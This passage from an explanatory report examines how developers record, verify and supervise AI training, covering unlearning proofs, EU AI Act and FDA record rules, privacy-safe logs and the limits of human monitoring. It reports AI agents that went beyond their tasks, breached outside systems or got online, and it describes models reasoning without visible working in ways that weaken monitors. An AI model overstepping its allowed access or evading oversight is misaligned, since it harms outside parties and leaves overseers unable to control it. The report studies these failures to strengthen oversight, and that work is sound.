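Cryptography can help with such a check. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), the company proves that it trained the model on a particular dataset. After a deletion request, it proves that it carried out the unlearning procedure correctly and that the deleted example is not in the new dataset. The researchers demonstrated this on regression models and neural networks. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, so the company doesn't have to reveal its model or other people's data. These proofs do not show that the unlearning procedure works well, or that the company has no other copy of the old model.

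Without such proofs, outsiders often test whether the model still answers as if it had seen the deleted data. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed that a company can fake the answers these tests look for, and that checks of the model's internal activations are harder to cheat.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that successful unlearning can also compromise someone else's privacy. Suppose a system reveals only the highest salary in its data, which is Alice's. If she has her record deleted, the system will reveal the next highest salary, which may be Bob's.

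In reinforcement learning, even replaying a run without the unwanted episodes may not remove all their influence, because the model generated later episodes after being changed by the unwanted ones. The developer would have to return to the last checkpoint before the first unwanted episode and generate new episodes from there.

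## What do laws and standards require to be recorded?

Developers need good records to undo an update, or to find the models that learned from a faulty one, but they may have little commercial reason to keep them. The European Union's AI Act will require some developers to keep records. It mostly requires logs of how a system operates and documents describing how its developer built and tested it. It does not clearly require a record of every training update.

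Most record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act (Council of the European Union, 2024) apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses it. The lender's model from earlier sections would be high-risk. Cursor's Composer normally would not be, because writing software is not a listed purpose, so the Act's main logging rules would not normally cover it even though it changes every five hours.

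### When the rules start

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessors that companies would need. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the same dates for the logging duty.

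The Act will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender that started using its model in 2026 and retrained it every year might argue that the design had never changed, even though retraining had changed every weight. A recital (an explanatory note) in the original Act treats a significant change as much the same as a substantial modification, so the lender's argument would depend on how regulators interpret that term.

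### What the event log must cover

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must capture events that help people to:

- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- monitor the system after its release
- monitor its day-to-day operation

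The Article lists specific log entries for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result, but the list includes nothing about training.

A wider reading could include model updates. If a system changes its own weights while in use, each update is an event in its lifetime, and a log without the updates could hardly show whether the system was approaching a substantial modification. This argument is weaker for a model that engineers retrain on their own computers and then install, because the training happens outside the installed system, which can log only the change of version.

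*Record keeping*, an online guide to the Article, notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. The guide suggests experiment tracking, unique identifiers for datasets, and a run identifier that lets engineers reconstruct how they produced a model. This is good advice, but a provider that kept only operational logs could reasonably argue that it had complied.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a learning system. A lender may wait two years to find out whether a borrower will repay, and by then it could have deleted the record of which model version approved the loan. The lender should keep the log for longer to suit the system's purpose, but it is the lender who initially decides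 what period is suitable.

### What the technical documentation must contain

The technical documentation comes closer to a history of training. The provider must write it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- the version of the system and how it relates to earlier versions
- the development steps, including any use of models or tools from other companies
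- the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system is meant to optimise
- the origin of the training data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- any changes planned in advance, and how the system will continue to comply after them
- relevant changes that the provider has made during the system's life

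With these documents, an investigator could trace much of a model's lineage and find out who signed its tests. Replaying an update would probably be impossible, because Annex IV does not mention checkpoints, random seeds or the order of the data, and it requires a description of each dataset, not a copy. The duty to describe "relevant changes" is also much weaker than a duty to log every update, so a provider that updated a high-risk model every five hours might cover a month of updates in one paragraph.

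Providers must also have a quality management system that includes written procedures for handling modifications and a statement of which staff are responsible for what. The Act lets providers decide whether these procedures require a named person to approve every release, as in the hospital log described earlier.

The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If a learning system goes on sale in 2028 and keeps changing within its original plan until 2040, the duty, read literally, ends in 2038, while the system is still in use. A substantial modification would legally create a new system and presumably restart the ten years.

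### Who may see the records

| Record | Minimum period | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Six months | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
| Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market | National authorities, and an outside assessor if there is one |
| Training and test data | None stated | National authorities and an outside assessor, where their work requires it |
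| Model weights | None stated | An outside assessor, if all other reasonable checks have failed |

For hiring, credit scoring and most other listed purposes, the provider of a high-risk system checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. A notified body, an independent organisation with government authority to assess products, takes part in assessing some biometric systems and products whose own safety laws require its involvement. It can demand further tests or carry them out itself.

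Deployers receive instructions that include the system's expected accuracy and any changes planned in advance. People affected by a decision cannot inspect the logs, although Article 86 lets many of them ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision.

The Digital Omnibus also gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, new powers over some systems. With some exceptions, these are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand explanations and order the company to keep any data and documents needed to check its compliance. Such an order could stop a company from deleting old training episodes, but it could not recover anything the company had never saved.

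### Rules aimed at learning

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The lender that wrongly rejects self-employed applicants, and then learns only from the loans it grants, has this problem. The Article doesn't prescribe specific measures, but to show that it had complied, the lender would probably need to record which decisions the model had influenced. It might also approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise reject, to see whether they repay.

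It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it once a year. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This description fits a system that updates itself after each interaction better than one that engineers retrain annually, although both can create the same feedback loop.

The human oversight rules in Article 14 cover the period when a system is in use. The provider must design the system so that people can monitor it, notice anomalies, override its outputs and stop it. If the system learns from its users, the people overseeing it may see the effects of an update as it happens. The Article does not require anyone to watch training that takes place before release.

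Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor the system after release, following a written plan, to find out whether it needs correcting. The original Act called for a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced the template with guidance due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

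### When a change needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

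The lender might write a plan that allows monthly retraining on new loans if accuracy stays above 85% and each age group's approval rate stays within three percentage points of its original level. The plan would cover an update that moved one group's rate by two points, but not one that moved it by five or began to use applicants' social media posts. For an update outside the plan, the lender would have to decide whether the change affected compliance. Since credit scoring doesn't require an outside assessor, the lender would normally write and approve the plan itself and judge each update against it.

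CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, discusses less obvious cases. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would legally make the retailer the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider would normally have to give the retailer technical documentation, explain the system's known failures and provide access for testing.

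Other changes to the same system are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain it on the past year's applications, which are the same kind of data as before but could shift the results for some demographic groups. Or the retailer might use the vendor's menu to lower the score needed for the shortlist, which would change who gets an interview without changing any weights.

CERRE also points out that providers can choose how much change their original assessment covers. They have an incentive to cover a lot. A plan that allowed retraining on "new data of any kind" would avoid most new assessments but barely limit the system, so regulators will need to judge the plans as well as the updates.

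The definition works least well when several systems depend on one another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm system is less sensitive for patients with a low risk score. The first provider recalibrates its system on more recent patients, as its plan allows, which makes the system more accurate for elderly people. But the scores now have a slightly different meaning, so the alarm system may perform worse without having been changed itself. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification. Staff could find the cause only if the alarm system's log recorded which version of the first system had produced each score.

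CERRE recommends that the Commission publish criteria, example lists and, where possible, numerical thresholds. It also cites EU product guidance, under which a company that modifies a product does not have to repeat tests on unchanged parts. A similar rule could make new assessments cheaper and reduce the temptation to write very broad plans. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

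### The logging standards

Companies will look to technical standards for much of the detail that Article 12 leaves out. If a company follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, regulators presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers.

The two relevant standards are ISO/IEC 24970, which is international, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that covers transparency and human oversight as well as logging. Members voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2025). Neither standard was finished by June 2026. The international one had reached its final draft, and the European one had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026).

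In Smith's account, the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European standards programme links such work to specific requirements of the Act, which creates the presumption of compliance. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model (a shared description of what log entries contain and how they relate). This could make it easier to combine a hospital's log with its supplier's. The standard is intended for use with a risk management system, so a company's assessment of its risks will probably shape what it logs. The abstract mentions events in AI systems but not training.

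### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a 2022 law lets the FDA approve some future changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into three parts:

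- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often they may happen, and whether they will apply to every device or only to some.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

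For the X-ray software described earlier, a plan might allow retraining twice a year on images from new scanners. Each new version would have to be at least as accurate as the authorised one, overall and on X-rays from portable machines. The version that gained 0.6 points overall but lost four on portable machines would fail. The manufacturer would have to record the failure and could not release that version under the plan. If the FDA had authorised the software only for adults, using it on children would be outside the plan, however well it performed.

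The manufacturer must use its quality system to document each change. The international quality standard that US rules now follow requires it to keep these records for the device's lifetime or two years after release, whichever is longer. FDA inspectors can examine the records, but the public usually sees only a summary of the plan. The guidance focuses on the methods and results of retraining, so a manufacturer could follow it without keeping everything needed to replay an update.

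These plans resemble the planned changes in the AI Act, but a regulator reviews the American plans before the device goes on sale. That should make it harder to get approval for a vague plan. Review alone does not prevent bio-creep, the slow decline described earlier, so a plan should also compare each new version with the one the FDA first authorised.

### Frontier models

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not fit the training runs of frontier laboratories well, because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of such models to keep up-to-date documentation of training and testing. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to comply.

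Developers that sign the code fill in a standard form on matters such as the training process, data sources and amount of computation. They keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. The AI Office can ask for this information, companies that build products on the model receive part of it, and the public gets a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, signatories also send the AI Office a report on the risks they assessed and the safeguards they chose, and update it when something important changes.

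California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a report before it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, which must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. As in the EU, the company making the change is the first to classify it.

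Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these publications, but they must keep the full text for five years. The largest developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request.

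A laboratory could follow both sets of rules and still lack the records needed to scan its past runs, as OpenAI did. Neither the European form nor the Californian reports clearly require a developer to keep the graders' inputs, and a summary of the training process would probably not have revealed that some graders had seen the models' reasoning.

### Logs that contain personal data

Many of the most useful records concern identifiable people. Article 12 requires face-matching systems to log the inputs that produced a match. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, and people can often have their data erased. These rules can conflict with the use of tamper-evident logs, which are meant to preserve every entry.

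The law resolves part of this conflict because the right to erasure does not apply to data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation. A rejected applicant therefore could not make the lender delete a log entry that the AI Act required it to keep. Once that obligation ended, the lender would need another justification for keeping the entry. The possibility of investigating an old update one day would probably not justify keeping every applicant's details for ten years.

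Training data can be harder to keep. The Omnibus allows developers to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If the lender used ethnicity to decide how much weight to give each past loan in training, it could not repeat that decision after deleting the ethnicity data. It could still replay the update if it had saved each loan's weight, but those weights might reveal something about a borrower's ethnicity.

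The simplest remedy is to keep personal data out of the permanent log. A lender's log might record that model 6 rejected application 48213 at 10:05, while a separate database links the application number to a person. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the link and the application. The log still shows what the model did and when, but the remaining details must not be enough to identify the person.

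Another remedy is to store a hash in place of the data. In the hash chain described earlier, each hash covered the full text of an entry, so deleting one entry would prevent an auditor from recomputing the chain. The lender can avoid this by hashing each entry first:

new hash = H(previous hash + H(entry))

The lender can then delete the entry and keep H(entry), and the auditor can still check the rest of the log. But a hash of something easy to guess gives little protection. There are only about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in under a second and look for a match. The lender should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete that number along with the entry. Until both are deleted, the hash may count as personal data, because the lender could link it to someone.

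Deleting encryption keys works better when copies of the data exist in many places. The lender encrypts each person's entries with a separate key and stores the keys outside the log. To erase someone's data, it destroys that person's key, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in old backups. The encrypted text doesn't change, so the hashes still match. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key and the encryption remains secure, which is hard to guarantee for a log that may last for decades.

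With all three remedies, an auditor can confirm that an entry existed and that nobody changed the others, but cannot find out what the deleted entry contained. The company should at least log the deletion, with the date, the number of entries, the legal reason and the person who authorised it, but without the name of the person whose data was erased. An auditor could then tell a lawful erasure from an attempt to hide evidence.

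## Can people supervise learning as it happens?

To prevent harm, someone has to approve each update before it takes effect, or watch the learning process and be able to stop it. An auditor who reads the log months later is too late to stop an update, but the review can still reveal slow changes and help people repair the damage.

Approval works best when updates are rare and come with evidence a person can judge. A hospital committee that receives a retrained X-ray model twice a year can read the test results for each version. Nobody could do this for every training step. OPEN-1B's developers made about 81,000 updates in four weeks, or one every 30 seconds, and a person approving one of them would have seen only slight changes to 1.6 billion numbers.

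A developer can instead require approval for a whole run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and is still working on the framework.

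Real-time monitoring is useful when a process can do harm before the next scheduled approval. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, AI agents run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access before resuming them.

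How quickly people need to act depends on whether they can undo the harm. If a run has damaged only the model's weights, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint the next day, losing a day's computing. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo anything the model has already done outside its sandbox.

### How well do people watch?

During the Second World War, radar operators sometimes missed signals after long periods at their screens. Mackworth (1948) studied this problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and had to respond whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour. Alternating half-hours of watching and rest prevented the decline.

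Software can monitor a training run continuously and alert a person when something looks wrong. But people with such help tend to check less for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

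Automation bias also affects experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

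Neither experiment involved a training run, and the radiologists saw far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make. With a real product they might check even less, because they would have fewer reasons to doubt it.

### Green's objection

Many laws address the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that the policies can do harm, because a government agency can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its output. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the supplier can then blame that official.

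Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports any human oversight they propose. The public could then review the plan and reject it. If the same rule applied to training runs, a laboratory could not count "staff monitor the run" as a safeguard until it had measured how often its staff notice and stop a fault.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that oversight fails easily, but try to set out what would make it work. Their group, which includes psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers, wrote partly in response to Article 14 of the EU AI Act. They define oversight as deliberate work by people to monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an organisation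 cannot show that its oversight works just by naming an overseer.

They also divide the work among people with different jobs. In one of their examples, software looks for bleeding in brain scans. They call it real-time oversight when a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report as it happens. Systemic oversight covers patterns across many patients, as when a developer notices that the software is getting worse and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining after reports from patients. The radiologist could check each scan well and still miss a slow decline that is obvious in a month's results.

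An overseer has to know when to act and have enough control to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Their framework is a proposal, and they say researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

### Do training, authority and better tools help?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these experiments tested badly prepared people with poor tools. Some evidence supports this, though the improvements have been partial.

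In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), another study with a simulated cockpit, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested whether teaching people about automation bias reduced their errors. The training made people less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but no more likely to notice events that the aid had missed. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. For a machine learning training run, this suggests that trained staff might get better at questioning an alert but would still overlook problems that never caused one.

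Better tools can reduce over-reliance, but people may dislike them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredient substitutions that would make meals lower in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI system. Designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the advice, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that chose tools based on staff preferences might choose less effective ones.

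Authority is harder to test in a laboratory, but outsiders can at least ask who has it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis that found no one publicly named as having the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. One publicly named role could approve a model's temporary use before an audit was complete, but the analysis found no publicly named role that could withdraw that approval. Someone inside the company may well have that power, but if staff are also unsure who it is, they could lose time during an incident.

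An organisation can test its supervisors by planting known faults among the cases they review. Airports do this with security staff by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose a laboratory plants 100 faulty episodes over a few months and its reviewers catch 70. Their true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 60% and 80%. Planting faults also means reviewers see faults more often, which may help them stay alert. The main weakness is that the laboratory can plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of.

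### A thousand alerts a day

Even excellent reviewers may have too much to review. Suppose a reinforcement learning run produces a million episodes a day, and an automated monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000 episodes. If each false alert takes ten minutes to check, each day's false alerts take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour working days.

Suppose also that ten episodes a day contain serious misbehaviour and that the monitor catches 90% of them:

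share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer who checks 48 alerts in a working day would find a real one about every two or three days. After a hundred false alarms in a row, the reviewer could easily dismiss the next alert too quickly. The volume is realistic for a large run, since Beam, the model mentioned earlier, averaged over 3.5 million episodes a day.

The run also continues at night. If the alerts arrive evenly, there is one every 86 seconds, and seven people have to be on duty at all times to keep up. With 40-hour weeks, that takes about 29 employees, not counting holiday cover. The seven on duty would still be busy 99% of the time, so a small burst of alerts would create a long queue, which matters a great deal if the developer has promised to respond within half an hour.

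A second automated check can reduce the work. If it dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones, people receive about ten false alerts and eight real ones a day, which take three hours to check. But the two checks together miss about two of the ten real cases, while the first alone misses one. Developers can also group alerts that have the same cause, so that one fault in a sandbox doesn't create 600 separate tasks.

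In practice, the developer may not know these rates. It can measure false alarms by checking the alerts, but missed cases produce no alerts. In this example, the first monitor misses one bad episode a day, so reviewers would have to read about three million unflagged episodes for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with effectiveness and limits that are poorly understood.

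### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

OpenAI has published unusually specific rules for supervising training. Before August 2026, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and not every run in which models used tools. It changed the rules after several of its models breached Hugging Face in July and early tests suggested that Astra, a model then in development, might have dangerous hacking abilities.

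OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools, including outside training and evaluation.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

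The most useful part of this arrangement is that work pauses by default when staff are uncertain. If work could continue until someone proved a violation, an unclear case could run all night while staff argued about it. However, each false alarm that staff cannot clear in time interrupts research, and if a laboratory has too many false alarms, managers will be tempted to raise the threshold for a critical alert.

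Even if everyone meets these limits, an hour can pass between the first sign of a problem and the pause. At Beam's average rate, a run would complete about 150,000 episodes in that time. An hour may also be far too long if a model has reached an outside computer.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored (the computing used to run models and generate their output). If a run used 1,000 GPUs to generate episodes, monitoring would need the equivalent of about 200 more. The overhead varies considerably between runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out the overall overhead. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of all its inference, for example, monitoring would add about 5% to its total inference compute.

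In October, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI was using in July, before it announced these rules.

### From alert to stop

On 20 September 2026, an alert about one of OpenAI's training runs fired at 10:02. A staff member acknowledged it at 10:05, but the run did not stop until 12:34. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and that staff ended it by hand.

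If the alert counted as critical, the August rule called for a pause by about 10:32, two hours before the run ended. The unwanted activity first succeeded about 12 minutes before the alert, so instant detection would have saved only that much time. The run continued for another 149 minutes after someone acknowledged the alert.

An acknowledgement shows only that someone has seen an alert. To find out what delayed a stop, an investigator would need separate log entries for the decision to stop, the command to stop, and the end of the model's output. Without them, the investigator couldn't tell a slow decision from a quick one followed by a broken stop button, and the two faults need different repairs.

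After the incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It also said it would not resume training the model involved.

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It covers every research workload that runs a model, including workloads that generate training episodes. At Beam's rate, a run would produce about 1,400 episodes in 35 seconds, compared with about 377,000 in the 152 minutes between the September alert and the stop.

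The 35 seconds start once the decision is made, so the limit doesn't help if a team spends two hours deciding. It addresses the mechanical part of the problem, as does the system's fail-safe design. If Control Room goes down, the models' output stops too, just as a train's dead man's handle applies the brakes when the driver lets go. But this means a fault in the stop system can now halt research on models that are behaving well. OpenAI will need to keep the system reliable, or its researchers will have a good reason to ask for exemptions.

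Developers can test a stop system with unannounced drills, much as they can test reviewers with planted faults. Each drill should start with an alert and end when the output stops, so it tests the people as well as the software. Drills should also take place at night and at weekends, when the person with authority to stop a large run may be hard to reach.

### Records that are harder to interpret

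Stopping quickly helps only if someone can recognise that a stop is needed. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in which AISI researchers asked 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and nonprofit organisations how recognising this could become harder. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. The researchers are uncertain about each one, but expect oversight to get worse overall unless developers act to preserve it.

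They worry most about the chain of thought, which they consider the most informative thing to monitor today. Even if developers never accidentally grade it, it could become less useful if models stop needing it. Future models might reason in lists of numbers that people cannot read, and the experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

Current models already need less written reasoning for some tasks. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing any working, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take those students up to about six minutes. A complete log of such an answer would contain only the question and the solution, so a supervisor would have no reasoning to read.

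AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to leave content out, the result does not show how often models do so in ordinary use.

If models' reasoning becomes less useful, supervisors can still monitor what the models do. Taylor and colleagues regard this as a minimum level of oversight that works when an action is obviously harmful. Deleting a security log is easy to recognise as harmful, but a small change to a reward function could be sabotage, an honest mistake or an improvement. A supervisor who saw only the edited line might not know which. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, but according to the report, the more advanced methods for doing so are too immature for broad use where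 safety depends on them.

The report also warns that future AI systems might store their memories as numbers, instead of the readable text most use now, or keep updating their weights between working sessions. If a company ran a thousand copies of a model and each learned from its own day's work, the company would have a thousand different models by the next morning. A test of the original model would no longer cover any of them, and an investigator would need a separate lineage for every copy.

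## When should continuous human supervision be required?

A company could keep a thousand copies of its model identical by not letting them learn in use. This is one of several positions on how much freedom a learning system should have, and each suits some systems better than others.

### Four positions

The most cautious rule would keep systems fixed in critical uses, so that test results and approvals stay valid. But a fixed model can get worse as the world changes, and calibration shifted at the two German hospitals mentioned earlier. The rule also doesn't cover training, which is still needed for the fixed model and, later, its replacement.

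A second position allows learning within approved limits, such as those in a pre-approved change plan. People judge the limits and tests once, and a program can then apply the tests to any number of updates. But a plan covers only the problems its writers thought of. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute deeply pessimistic about advanced AI, argues that any list of warning signs for frontier models will be incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case from that year, in which staff who tried out a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions.

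Others would require live supervision only above some level of risk. Several companies' policies already work roughly like this. The policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) typically require tests during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the High threshold needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

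A threshold concentrates effort where the risk is greatest, but somebody has to notice that a model has crossed it. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI only determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, and then extended monitoring to everything the model did with tools.

The fourth position concerns AI systems that improve AI systems. Principle 22 of the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference of AI researchers, calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth, but it doesn't specify the measures. The 2024 Beijing statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, goes further. It says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of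 similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help. One good argument for this rule is that people can normally check a system with tests it had no part in making, but a system that writes its successor's training code may also write the tests for that successor.

MIRI would go beyond all four positions. It wants developers to estimate the total risk of an approach and halt it if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. On that view, good supervision alone does not justify a dangerous run.

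### Cost and competition

Close supervision takes substantial resources for monitoring and can also delay research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It also had to move individual research jobs to more secure systems, and many were still waiting in mid-August.

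Developers can reduce the computing needed for monitoring by checking in layers. OpenAI runs small detectors on the model's internal activity at every token and sends possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more computing. As an invented example, suppose the detectors add 2% to a run's computing and flag one episode in 100. If the next check uses as much computing as generating the episode, it adds 1%. If that check passes one in 100 of its cases to an investigator that uses 100 times as much computing as an episode, the investigator adds another 1%. The total is 4%, whereas sending every episode to the investigator would multiply the run's computing by about 100. OpenAI's own estimate is higher, at about 20%. The saving also depends on the detectors, because a problem they miss never reaches the later checks.

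Competition is a harder objection, since a laboratory that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the summer's pause, "I think it is a good time to slow down," as quoted by the newsletter thezvi. But the company also describes its pauses as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reflects the same pressure, since it allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

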